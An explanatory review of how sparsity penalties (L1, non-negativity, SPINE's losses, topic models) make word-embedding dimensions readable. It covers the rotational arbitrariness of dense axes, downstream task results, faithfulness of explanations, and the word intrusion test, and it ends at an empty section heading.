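# Sparse Representations and Sparse Explanations: Sparsity Penalties on Word Embeddings and Their Limits

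## Word vectors and three places where sparsity can be sought

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. Longer texts can have embeddings too. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) describes these as a backbone of many language systems, search in particular. Software compares two texts by comparing their vectors. This works well, but a reader usually can't tell what the individual numbers mean.

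Since about 2012, researchers have tried to make the numbers in word vectors readable by adding a sparsity penalty, a term in the training objective that pushes most of the numbers for any one word to exactly zero. They hope that each remaining number will stand for a recognisable concept. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) trace one line of work from non-negative sparse embedding, an early method for word vectors, to the sparse autoencoders that researchers now train on the internal activations of language models.

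### How a word gets its numbers

Embeddings rest on the distributional hypothesis, which linguists formulated in the 1950s. According to this hypothesis, words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with the word "ongchoi". A reader who doesn't know the word but sees that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice will guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard appear in similar contexts.

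The simplest way to turn company into numbers is to count it. Jurafsky and Martin give these counts from Wikipedia, where each cell records how often the column word appears near the row word:

| | computer | data | pie |
|---|---|---|---|
| information | 3325 | 3982 | 5 |
| digital | 1670 | 1683 | 5 |
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 442 |

Each row is a vector. Two rows can be compared by their dot product, which is found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. Dividing the dot product by the product of the vectors' lengths gives the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The cosine between "information" and "digital" is 0.996, while the cosine between "information" and "cherry" is 0.018.

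Each dimension of this table, meaning one position across all words, has a name. A full count vector has one position for each word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000 in total. It is sparse, meaning that nearly all its positions hold zero, because most pairs of words never occur near each other.

A dense vector is much shorter, typically 50 to 1,000 positions, and nearly all of them hold some non-zero number, positive or negative. Word2vec, the best-known method for learning such vectors, starts by giving each word random numbers. It then moves through a text and adjusts them. On reaching "a tablespoon of apricot jam", the program nudges the vector for "apricot" and the vector for "jam" so that their dot product rises, and it lowers the dot product of "apricot" with a few words drawn at random, such as "Tolstoy". (Each word in fact has two vectors, one for its role as target and one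 for its role as context.) For a target w, a true neighbour c and random words n, the quantity to minimise is

−log σ(c·w) − Σ log σ(−n·w),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The vectors enter this formula only through dot products.

Jurafsky and Martin report that dense vectors do better than sparse counts in every language-processing task. One likely reason is that count vectors have separate, unrelated columns for "car" and "automobile", so a word found near one looks different from a word found near the other. But the columns of a dense vector, unlike those of a count vector, have no names.

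### Why the axes of a dense embedding are arbitrary

The dimensions of a dense embedding carry some meaning. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, trained 300-dimensional vectors with GloVe, another standard method, and compared them with human-made word categories. In dimension 57, words for jobs averaged 0.44 while the whole vocabulary averaged −0.05, so that dimension carries some information about jobs. In dimension 221, words for jobs averaged 0.38, but the whole vocabulary averaged 0.37, so the high average there does not set jobs apart. Meaning of this kind is spread unevenly over many dimensions, few of which match a concept a person would name.

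The reason is that rotating all the word vectors together changes their coordinates but not the relations between the words. In a two-dimensional toy embedding where "cat" is (2, 1) and "dog" is (1, 2), the dot product is 2×1 + 1×2 = 4. Rotating both vectors 45 degrees counterclockwise around the origin moves "cat" to (0.71, 2.12) and "dog" to (−0.71, 2.12), and the dot product is still −0.5 + 4.5 = 4. A reader of the rotated version might conclude that the first dimension separates cats from dogs and that the second means "pet", but could not have read either meaning off the original coordinates.

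The same holds in any number of dimensions. A rotation is a matrix Q for which QᵀQ is the identity, so the dot product of Qu and Qv is uᵀQᵀQv, which equals u·v. If one rotates all word vectors and all context vectors together, the word2vec objective keeps its value, so further training on that objective would not turn the vectors back. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) shows this formally for word2vec, GloVe and the older latent semantic analysis. In 300 dimensions, one can turn the axes through 44,850 independent angles without changing any dot product.

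Stretching the word vectors along some direction and shrinking the context vectors to compensate also leaves the value of the objective unchanged, but it changes the cosines between words. Carrington and colleagues conclude that part of one embedding's apparent advantage over another in word-similarity tests may come from an arbitrary choice among equally good solutions.

Training the same model twice shows that the orientation of its axes is arbitrary. Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, trained two models with identical settings on the Russian Wikipedia and listed the 50 words with the highest values and the 50 with the lowest on each dimension. Rotating both models to their principal axes, the directions along which the vectors vary most, made the lists for the leading dimensions overlap far more than the lists for the raw dimensions had. Much of the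 difference between the two models was therefore in how their axes were oriented. Zobnin also proposed an interpretability score for each dimension, which is high when similar words have similar values on it, and proved that rotation does not change the total across all dimensions. By that score, rotation can make some dimensions clearer only by making others less clear.

This argument concerns the objective, but the training algorithm can introduce a dependence on the axes. Plain gradient descent, which Jurafsky and Martin use to explain word2vec, does not. Adam, a popular alternative, can, because it rescales its steps separately for each coordinate. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) compares the two on a small matrix-fitting problem. A general rotation of the starting point left the result of gradient descent unchanged to within rounding error, but changed the matrix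 Adam reached by about a third of its size. Averaged over random starting points, however, no set of axes can be the best one for Adam.

The same issue arises inside transformers, the networks behind current language models. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that individual coordinates of a transformer's main internal vector have special significance, contrary to theory, and provisionally attributed this to the Adam optimizer. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) found that separately trained transformers compute the same function in coordinates that differ by an essentially random rotation. These findings are slightly in tension, but neither gives a reason to expect a coordinate to match a concept a person could name.

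### L0, L1 and the choice of axes

Sparsity penalties use two measures of a vector. L0 is the number of non-zero entries, and L1 is the sum of the entries' absolute values. For (0, 3, 0, −1), L0 is 2 and L1 is 4.

The L1 norm and L0 both change under rotation, unlike a dot product. The vector (1, 0) has an L1 norm of 1. Rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (0.71, 0.71). Its ordinary length is still 1, but its L1 norm is now 1.41 and its L0 has gone from 1 to 2. In 300 dimensions, the L1 norm of a vector of length 1 ranges from 1, when only one position is nonzero, to 17.3, when all positions have the same magnitude. So if an L1 term is added to an objective that depends only on dot products, solutions that used to tie no longer do. The total is lowest for axes on which the word vectors have small values in most positions.

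L0 would also settle the tie, and it is the quantity people care about when they ask for few active positions, but it is hard to minimise. Shrinking an entry from 0.5 to 0.001 leaves L0 unchanged, so an algorithm that improves a solution in small steps gets no signal until the entry reaches zero. L1 falls steadily as the entry shrinks. Its slope is as steep for a tiny entry as for a large one, which is why it drives entries to exactly zero. The slope of the L2 penalty, a sum of squares, by contrast fades as an entry gets small. But L1 is a stand-in for L0, and it depends on the size of the non-zero entries as well as their number. The vector (3, 0) has a higher L1 than (1, 1), although it has fewer non-zero entries.

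Statisticians faced the same choice of axes in factor analysis long before word embeddings. Factor analysis explains many measured variables, such as answers to a personality questionnaire, by a few hidden factors, and infinitely many rotations of the factors fit the data equally well. In *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using L^p Losses and Related Inference Problems*, Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2022) proved that when each variable depends on at most one factor, minimising L1 recovers the true axes under mild conditions, up to their order and sign. They also built a counterexample with seven variables and two factors, in which some variables depend on both factors. In that example, minimising L1 gives the wrong axes and fewer zeros than the true solution, while a penalty on the square roots of the absolute values recovers the true axes. Liu and colleagues still advise starting with L1, because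 the two penalties gave similar results in most of their simulations and real data. An L1 penalty will always pick out some axes, but they are the right ones only if the data have a sparse structure.

### Three things that can be sparse

The same word, and often the same penalty, applies to three different objects.

One place to seek sparsity is the representation, where sparsity means that each word, token or text has few active positions in its vector. The penalty applies to the vectors' entries.

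Sparsity can also be sought in the model, by counting the weights or connections that are not zero. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, studied this case for logistic regression, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs. With 100 training examples and up to 1,000 inputs, only one of them relevant, an L1 penalty on the weights kept the error very low, while an L2 penalty let it climb towards 0.5, which is chance level. The explanation is again rotation. A method that treats all axes alike cannot exploit the fact that the relevant information lies on one of them. Ng proved that any learning method whose predictions don't change when the inputs are rotated can need a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs, even if a single input decides everything. With L1, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm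 of the number of inputs.

The last object is the explanation of one decision, whose sparsity is the number of items needed to account for that decision. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank's model that refuses someone a large loan because the applicant has no credit history. The model may weigh dozens of factors, and several may favor the applicant, but the missing credit history is enough to account for the refusal. The paper's Sparse Explanation Value is a count of this kind. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024) adds that a person subject to a decision has no interest in variables that played no part in it, so the size of the whole model is the wrong measure for that person.

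Making one of these objects sparse does not make the others sparse. Suppose each word vector has 1,000 positions and only 5 are active. The average of the vectors in a 200-word review may still have several hundred active positions. If a classifier takes this average as input and has a weight for each position, a full explanation of its output has several hundred items, even though every word in the review has a sparse representation. The loan case shows the reverse, since a model with many terms yields an explanation with one.

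### Plausible and faithful

A short explanation can also be wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that researchers often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible, but none of the highlights would show how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that when people judge the quality of an explanation, they measure only its plausibility. They cannot judge whether it is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to do that, they would not need the explanation.

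Tests of faithfulness therefore have to involve the model. Erasure, for example, removes the words that an explanation cites as important and checks whether the model's decision changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) spells out that the explanation must be able to fail such a test. If a method gives the same explanation after someone replaces the model's weights with random numbers, it explains nothing about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model loses some information.

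A dimension of a word embedding can be easy to interpret yet have no effect on a model's output. The usual check on a dimension is the word intrusion test, in which people try to pick out an outsider placed among the dimension's top words. A dimension whose top words are "plum", "pear", "cherry" and "apricot" would pass easily. If a classifier uses these vectors to judge whether a review is favourable, but gives the fruit dimension zero weight, the label "fruit" still describes the word list well, but an explanation that cites it for any verdict is false. The classifier's verdicts can't identify the right axes either, because rotating the vectors and weights together leaves every verdict unchanged.

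Does a sparsity penalty produce features that a model uses, or only features that people can name? And does a sparse representation give a short and faithful explanation of a particular decision the model made?

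## How a sparsity penalty is imposed on word vectors

When psychologists ask people to list the properties of a concrete concept, such as a dog, their pooled answers contain roughly 10 to 20. People name what the thing has or does and leave out what it lacks, such as a dog's lack of wheels. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012), in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, used this pattern as a guide for word vectors. They argued that a believable model of word meaning should have many kinds of property available, use only a few of them for any one word, and store only positive facts. In such a vector, most values are zero and none are negative.

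Dense vectors have neither quality. Murphy and colleagues built some with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of compressing a table of counts into fewer dimensions. The nearest neighbours of "pear" in these vectors are good matches, namely "mango", "plum", "cranberry", "blueberry" and "melon". But on the dimension where "pear" has its largest value, the top words are "action", "records" and "government". Murphy and colleagues wanted a method that merges synonyms, as SVD does, but keeps the zeros of raw count vectors.

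Several methods of this kind appeared between 2012 and 2020. All of them give each word one fixed vector, and they are now of historical interest. Panigrahi, Simhadri and Bhattacharyya (2019) already acknowledged in *Word2Sense* that BERT and ELMo, which compute a new vector for a word in each sentence, were more accurate.

### Non-negative sparse embedding

The method of Murphy and colleagues, non-negative sparse embedding (NNSE), approximates one large table by the product of two others. One of the two is a dictionary, a learned set of k directions. The other has a row for each word, and the row specifies how much of each direction to add up in order to reproduce the word's original vector. This row is the word's new embedding. If xᵢ is the original vector of word i, aᵢ its new vector and D the dictionary, NNSE minimises

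Σᵢ ( ‖xᵢ − aᵢD‖² + λ‖aᵢ‖₁ ).

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the L1 penalty. Murphy and colleagues set the penalty's strength, λ, to 0.05. No entry of aᵢ may be negative, and no direction in the dictionary may be longer than 1.

The limit on length prevents the penalty from being reduced by rescaling alone. Without it, one could make every direction ten times longer and every entry of aᵢ ten times smaller. This would cut the penalty to a tenth without changing the reconstruction or making any entry zero.

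Murphy and colleagues built the original vectors xᵢ from a large collection of web pages. They counted which documents each word occurred in and which words it had grammatical relations with, then replaced each count by a measure of how far it exceeded chance. They compressed each of the two tables to 1,000 dimensions with SVD and joined the results, so NNSE started from 2,000 dense numbers for each of 35,560 words. Like its successors, it recoded a dense embedding, although later papers tend to describe it as factorising the counts themselves. The dictionary, unlike the word vectors, may contain negative values because the SVD vectors have negative entries, which no sum of non-negative directions with non-negative weights could reproduce.

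Finding aᵢ is a convex problem when the dictionary is fixed, so any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best one. The same is true of finding the dictionary when the word vectors are fixed, but not of finding both together. The algorithm therefore alternates between the two. *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (2009), which introduced the algorithm, proves only that it converges to a stationary point, where small changes bring no further gain. The L1 penalty removes the free choice among rotations, but two runs may still settle on different dictionaries, and therefore on different axes.

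Murphy and colleagues trained versions with 50, 300 and 1,000 dimensions, in which a word uses an average of 9.0, 28.8 and 51.1 dimensions respectively. The paper reports 99.95% zeros for the largest version, which cannot be right, because each word would then use only half a dimension on average. Using 51.1 of 1,000 dimensions implies about 94.9% zeros. The same calculation gives the percentages printed for the two smaller versions.

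A word in the largest version of NNSE uses about three times as many dimensions as the number of properties people list for a word. The dimensions also differ in kind from those properties. "Motorbike" has a value of 0.69 on a dimension whose top words include "bike" and "harley", 0.35 on one with "canoe" and "scooter", 0.15 on one about car dealers, and 0.10 on one with "attorney" and "malpractice". These are mostly topics in which motorbikes come up, whereas a person would say that a motorbike has two wheels and an engine. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that NNSE could not model the property-listing task that their argument started from.

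### What the L1 penalty does to the values

A small example shows where the zeros come from. Suppose that the directions in the dictionary are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and all are at right angles to one another. Then each position of the new vector can be worked out separately. Let z be the projection of the original vector on a direction, which is their dot product and the value that the position would take without any penalty. The method looks for the number a, zero or greater, that minimises

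(z − a)² + λa.

The slope of this expression is zero at a = z − λ/2. If that number is negative, the best allowed value is 0. Theodoridis, Kopsinis and Slavakis (2012) derive the general rule, which also covers negative values, in *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing*. The rule moves every projection towards zero by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it would cross zero.

With λ = 0.2, the amount to subtract is 0.1, so a word whose projections on four directions are 0.9, 0.3, 0.05 and −0.4 gets the vector (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0). The table compares this result with those of other penalties. The L2 penalty uses the same λ, and the L0 penalty adds 0.01 for each non-zero entry, so its threshold is also 0.1.

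| Projection | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.05 | −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, no negative values | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| L1, negative values allowed | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |
| L2, no negative values | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0 |
| L0, no negative values | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The two zeros in the first row have different causes. The projection of 0.05 becomes zero because keeping it would lower the squared error by only 0.0025 and raise the penalty by 0.01. The projection of −0.4 is larger in size than the 0.3 that remains, and it becomes zero only because it is negative. An overcomplete dictionary, which has more directions than the original vector has dimensions, can make up for this by including a direction that points the opposite way.

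The L1 penalty also shrinks the surviving values, which is an unintended side effect. Lowering the first entry from 0.9 to 0.8 adds 0.01 to the squared error but cuts the penalty by 0.02, so the method lowers it. Because the penalty subtracts the same 0.1 from every surviving value, small values lose proportionally more. The first entry was three times the second before the penalty and is four times the second after it. The values in the L0 row are not distorted this way. *High dimensional thresholded regression and shrinkage effect* (2016) contrasts the two rules as soft and hard thresholding, where a hard threshold leaves every value above it unchanged. *L-PASSO* (2026) analyses a logarithmic penalty that lies between the two. Its shrinkage falls towards zero as the value grows, while L1 shrinkage stays constant. Shrinkage became a practical concern again when researchers trained sparse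 autoencoders on language models.

The effect of a given λ depends on how the squared error is scaled and on how long the original vectors are. Murphy and colleagues used a software package called SPAMS, and the documentation that the French research institute Inria hosts for it puts a factor of ½ before the squared error. With that factor, the rule subtracts λ instead of λ/2. NNSE's setting of 0.05 therefore subtracts 0.025 under the published formula, but 0.05 if Murphy and colleagues passed the same number to the software.

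Learned dictionaries are not orthonormal, so directions can overlap and the entries have to be found jointly. If two directions are identical, then (0.8, 0), (0, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.4) all give the same reconstruction and the same L1. If they are merely similar, a slight advantage can decide which one gets the whole value. Xia and Zhu (2023), in *Interpretable Neural Embedding with Sparse Words Self-Representation*, object to L1 on this ground, because it tends to pick one word from a group of closely related words, largely arbitrarily. A zero on some dimension therefore doesn't show that the dimension is irrelevant to the word, since a near-duplicate may have taken its place.

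### Recoding finished vectors into a longer list

NNSE needed a large corpus and a pipeline for counting. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, started instead from vectors that others had already trained and published, so the method needs no text at all. In the notation used above, they minimised

Σᵢ ( ‖xᵢ − aᵢD‖² + λ‖aᵢ‖₁ ) + τ‖D‖².

The last term replaces NNSE's limit on the length of the directions. Faruqui and colleagues set τ to 0.00001, which kept the directions close to length 1. The dictionary is overcomplete, with 10 or 20 times as many directions as the original vectors have dimensions. Faruqui and colleagues applied the method to four sets of vectors. The first two were GloVe and skip-gram, a form of word2vec. The third, Global Context, came from a neural network that uses the whole document as well as neighbouring words,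 and the fourth drew on translated texts in several languages. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| Starting vectors | λ | Original length | New length | Zeros | Non-zero entries per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 1.0 | 300 | 3,000 | 91% | about 270 |
| Skip-gram | 0.5 | 300 | 3,000 | 92% | about 240 |
| Global Context | 1.0 | 50 | 500 | 98% | about 10 |
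| Multilingual | 0.1 | 48 | 960 | 93% | about 67 |

The percentages make these vectors look sparser than they are. A GloVe word goes from 300 non-zero numbers to about 270, and a multilingual word has more non-zero numbers after the transformation than before it. After the transformation, different words use different positions, whereas dense vectors use every position for every word. The averages can also mislead for familiar words. Faruqui and colleagues plot six words from the Global Context set and report that the three animal words share 102 active dimensions, about ten times the total for the average word in that set.

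In theory an L1 penalty produces exact zeros, but Faruqui and colleagues note that ordinary gradient steps on an L1 objective fail to give sparse solutions in bounded time. They instead used an algorithm that keeps a running average of the reconstruction error's gradient for each entry, and sets the entry to exactly zero as long as the magnitude of that average is at most λ.

The method has two versions. Method A, which produced the figures in the table, allows negative values. Method B forbids them and then replaces every non-zero value with 1, so each dimension becomes a yes-or-no property of the word. Later papers often describe the vectors of Faruqui and colleagues as non-negative, which is true only of method B. Most of the paper's analysis, including its word intrusion test, concerns method A.

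Faruqui and colleagues chose λ and the length of the vectors based on scores on a word-similarity test, considering only settings that made at least 90% of the vector entries zero. They did not consider how easily people could interpret the dimensions when making this choice.

### SPINE and its authors' case against L1

Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, replaced the factorisation with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a middle layer. The name stands for sparse interpretable neural embeddings. For an input vector x, the network computes

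z = f(xW₁ + b₁) and x̃ = zW₂ + b₂,

where z is the new word vector, x̃ is the reconstruction, and the W's and b's are learned numbers. The rows of W₂ serve as the dictionary. The function f is a capped activation. It turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1, and leaves the rest as they are. Every entry of z therefore lies between 0 and 1, and exact zeros are possible.

NNSE and the method of Faruqui and colleagues search for the best sparse vector for each word separately. SPINE computes each word's sparse vector in one step, using the same W₁ for all words. Subramanian and colleagues trained it on 300-dimensional GloVe and word2vec vectors for 15,000 frequent words, with 1,000 units in the middle layer. They added random noise to each input and trained the network to recover the clean vector, which made the sparse vectors 6% sparser with a similar reconstruction error.

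The training objective adds two sparsity terms to the reconstruction error, each with a weight of 1. The average sparsity loss applies to each dimension's mean value across all words. If the mean exceeds a target of 0.15, the loss is the square of the excess, and otherwise it is zero. This loss is the same for a dimension with the value 0.5 for each of four words as for one with the values 1, 1, 0 and 0, although only the second has any zeros. The partial sparsity loss therefore adds z(1 − z) for each entry z, which is 0 when z is 0 or 1 and largest, at 0.25, when z is 0.5. The four words contribute 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Training with this term gave 22% more sparsity on GloVe and 67% more on word2vec at a comparable reconstruction error.

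Subramanian and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty in place of these two terms, but to get equally coherent dimensions they had to make it so strong that the reconstruction became poor. They measured coherence with an automatic score of how well a dimension's top words go together. They attribute the poor reconstruction to L1 pushing every value towards 0, while their own loss pushes values towards either 0 or 1. The slope of z(1 − z) is 1 − 2z. Near zero the slope is close to 1, so the term acts much like an L1 penalty. At 0.8 the slope is −0.6, so the term pushes the value up. Their loss therefore tends to inflate large values, which L1 would shrink.

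Their other objection is that L1 does not depend on how the non-zero values are distributed over the dimensions. Suppose that four words share two dimensions with values of 0 or 1. In one arrangement, all four words have a 1 on the second dimension and the first is never used. In another, two words have a 1 on the first dimension and the other two have a 1 on the second. The total L1 is 4 in both cases. With a target of 0.15, the average sparsity loss is (1 − 0.15)² ≈ 0.72 for the first arrangement and 2 × (0.5 − 0.15)² ≈ 0.25 for the second, which tells the words apart. The reconstruction error also favours the second arrangement, because a dimension with the same value for every word carries no information about any of them. Unlike L1, the average sparsity loss adds to that pressure.

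These arguments are sensible, but there is little evidence for them. Subramanian and colleagues describe the comparison with L1 in a paragraph and give no figures. They also chose SPINE's settings by the same automatic coherence score, subject to a limit on the reconstruction error. The average sparsity loss also does not penalise a dimension that no word uses, because it applies only to means above the target.

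SPINE's vectors are not especially sparse. Xia and Zhu found that 85% of the values in these vectors were zero, which leaves about 150 active dimensions per word. They also trained SPINE twice and found only 7% overlap between the runs' top five dimensions. This would be a serious problem for anyone who treats the dimensions as facts about the words, but Xia and Zhu do not explain how they matched dimensions between runs. The units are numbered arbitrarily, so comparing them by number would show little overlap even if both runs had learned the same dimensions in a different order.

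### Dimensions made from topics and from words

Two later methods obtained sparse vectors in other ways. Word2Sense, by Panigrahi and colleagues, uses a topic model, a statistical method designed to find themes in a collection of documents, instead of the usual sparsity penalty. It treats all the words that occur near a given word as one document. The model then infers 3,000 "senses", each a list of probabilities for the words in the vocabulary, and describes each word as a mixture of senses. A prior assumption built into the model favours mixtures of few senses. Panigrahi and colleagues merged nearly identical senses, which left 2,250, and then kept only the 75 largest values for each word and set the rest to zero.

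An L1 penalty would have had no effect here, because a word's values are never negative and always add up to 1, so their L1 norm is 1 however many senses the word has. The final cut lowered average precision from 0.791 to 0.751 on a test of whether one word's meaning includes another's, as "animal" includes "dog". But the senses are often easy to recognise. The top 15 for "cell" include biological cells, prisons, batteries, mobile phones and the cells of a table.

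In all the methods so far, a person has to guess what a dimension stands for from its top words. *Word Equations* (Templeton, 2020) avoids this guessing by using words as the dictionary. The objective is still reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, but the dictionary is fixed in advance. It consists of the dense vectors of 3,000 common nouns, verbs and adjectives, and 11 vectors for grammatical properties such as being a noun or being in the past tense. Most of the grammatical vectors are averages, for instance over all nouns. Because the dictionary is fixed, only the sparse vectors have to be found, which is a convex problem.

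Each word then becomes an equation made up of other words. The equation for "carbon" begins with 0.79 × nitrogen and includes 0.30 × fossil, 0.13 × wood and 0.073 × greenhouse. Templeton allows negative values, which departs from the idea of storing only positive facts. At the main setting, a penalty strength of 0.35, a word has about 20 non-zero entries, which is close to the number of properties that people list. But Templeton computes the grammatical entries directly, without a penalty, so they are almost never zero. In the equation for "carbon", 11 of the 20 terms are grammatical.

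A ready-made label can also mislead. In a classifier of film reviews built on these vectors, the dimension labelled "shall" counted in a review's favour, which makes little sense from the label alone. Its top words were "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby". Templeton concluded that it stood for a formal, slightly archaic tone, which is rare in angry internet comments.

The methods differ widely in how many numbers they use for a word:

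| Method | Starting point | Dimensions | Active per word | Source of the zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSE, by Murphy and colleagues | compressed counts | 1,000 | 51 | L1, no negative values |
| Method A, by Faruqui and colleagues | GloVe | 3,000 | about 270 | L1 |
| SPINE, by Subramanian and colleagues | GloVe or word2vec | 1,000 | about 150 | capped activation and two sparsity losses |
| Word2Sense, by Panigrahi and colleagues | counts | 2,250 | at most 75 | topic model and a cut-off |
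| Word Equations, by Templeton | FastText, a relative of word2vec | 3,011 | about 20 | L1, fixed dictionary |

### Effects on other tasks

To test whether readable vectors are less useful, researchers used them in downstream tasks, which are other language tasks that take word vectors as input. Murphy and colleagues compared NNSE with SVD on judging word similarity, sorting words into categories and finding synonyms. They also used the vectors to try to predict the brain activity of nine people who were thinking about 60 everyday things. The two methods' best scores were about equal, but on the three word tests SVD reached its best scores with 200 to 300 dimensions, while NNSE needed at least 1,000.

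Faruqui and colleagues reported that sparse vectors improved average performance across seven tasks. One task compares the cosines between word vectors with human ratings of similarity. In the other six, a simple classifier predicts, for example, whether a sentence from a film review is favourable, what type of answer a question calls for, or whether a message comes from a baseball or a hockey newsgroup. Averaged over all tasks and all four sets of vectors, the score rose 4.2 points, from 71.0 to 75.2. The yes-or-no vectors of method B gained 4.8. The exception was word similarity, where sparsity lowered the skip-gram score from 43.6 to 41.7 and the multilingual score from 28.7 to 28.1.

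It isn't clear that sparsity caused these gains. The new vectors are also ten or twenty times longer, and length alone helps a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Because x is approximately aD, any weighted sum of the dense entries approximately equals some weighted sum of the sparse ones. A linear classifier on the sparse vectors can therefore closely match any linear classifier on the dense ones, and with 3,000 adjustable weights instead of 300, it can also make distinctions that a classifier on the dense vectors cannot. The results fit this explanation. The vectors with 50 and 48 dimensions gained 5.3 and 6.7 points, while the two sets with 300 dimensions gained 3.2 and 1.4. For GloVe, the average score rose as the new vectors grew to ten times the original length. When Faruqui and colleagues made vectors sparse at their original length, the average fell from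 71.0 to 69.0 with one rule and to 69.8 with another. But those rules cut off the original values without learning a dictionary, so they do not cleanly separate the effect of length from that of sparsity.

SPINE's results were mixed. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except in the last row, which gives the correlation with human ratings multiplied by 100.

| Task | GloVe | SPINE from GloVe | word2vec | SPINE from word2vec |
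|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.5 | 72.7 |
| Question types | 82.8 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 92.4 |
| Sports newsgroups | 95.5 | 96.2 | 92.8 | 94.0 |
| Religion newsgroups | 79.4 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 82.6 |
| Computer newsgroups | 71.7 | 77.5 | 72.7 | 74.4 |
| Structure of noun phrases | 73.1 | 74.9 | 78.1 | 75.4 |
| Word similarity | 66.8 | 64.8 | 68.4 | 62.8 |

SPINE improved results on all six classification tasks when it started from GloVe vectors, but when it started from word2vec it improved three and made three worse. Word similarity scores fell in both cases. Several of these differences are too small to mean much. The religion test has 717 messages, so the drop from 83.1 to 82.6 with word2vec is a difference of about four messages. When Xia and Zhu repeated the religion test with GloVe, SPINE lost 0.8 points instead of gaining four.

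Panigrahi and colleagues ran the same six classification tasks with word2vec vectors of their own. SPINE did worse than word2vec on five of the six. The method of Faruqui and colleagues did better than word2vec on five, but its average gain was only about two thirds of a point. Word2Sense also beat word2vec on five tasks and came close to it on most similarity tests. The large gain of 2015 therefore seems to have depended a good deal on the choice of initial dense vectors. These tests do support the claim that a simple classifier can perform about as well with sparse vectors as with dense ones.

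Comparing individual words differs from classification, probably because the comparison uses the cosine. Suppose a dictionary has two directions with a cosine of 0.9 between them, and one word uses only the first while another uses only the second. The words' original vectors are very similar, but their sparse vectors share no active dimensions and have a cosine of 0. A classifier can compensate by giving both dimensions the same weight, but the cosine has no adjustable weights.

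Templeton's results on analogies support this account. The task is to complete puzzles such as "man is to king as woman is to what?" by adding and subtracting vectors. Dense FastText vectors solved 88% of them, and sparse vectors with an average of 127 non-zero entries solved 50%. When Templeton multiplied the same sparse vectors by the dictionary to reconstruct dense ones, they solved 83%, so the sparse vectors had kept nearly all the information, but comparing them directly did not recover it. With about 20 entries per word, the sparse vectors solved 20% and the reconstructed ones only 33%, so the stronger penalty had also removed much of the information the task needs. Classification accuracy changed little at that sparsity, rising from 85.4% to 86.5% on film reviews and falling from 84.2% to 84.0% on question types.

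Subramanian and colleagues also found a conflict between readable and useful vectors when they varied the size of SPINE's middle layer. The dimensions became less coherent with 500 units and more coherent with 2,000 or more, but at the larger sizes the scores on other tasks dropped severely. In the extreme case, each word would have its own dimension. Every dimension would then have an obvious meaning, but the vectors would contain no information about which words are alike.

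## Testing dimensions with human judges

Most claims that sparse word vectors are readable rest on one experiment, the word intrusion test. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) introduced it in *Reading Tea Leaves* for topic models, which describe each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of word probabilities. Users of these models usually assumed that a topic's most probable words formed a theme. Chang and colleagues tested this by mixing a word that didn't belong, the intruder, into a topic's top five words and asking people to find it.

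In the set "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people pick "apple" as the intruder, because the other words are animals. In "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", they can only guess. The share of people who find the intruder therefore shows how well the top words go together, without anyone having to name the theme.

The intruder has a low probability in the topic under test, so it is unlikely to fit the theme. It also has a high probability in some other topic, so that people can't reject it just for being rare. Eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, judged each set. Chang and colleagues told the workers to go by meaning, not by grammar or spelling, and removed proper nouns because early trials had required too much general knowledge.

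The study compared three kinds of topic model, and the one that usually predicted unseen documents best had the least readable topics, so good predictions can't replace a test with readers. A single stray word can also ruin a topic's score. One topic's top words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight judges picked "taxis" instead of the actual intruder, so the topic scored close to zero even though its other four words share an obvious theme.

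### Scores for sparse and dense vectors

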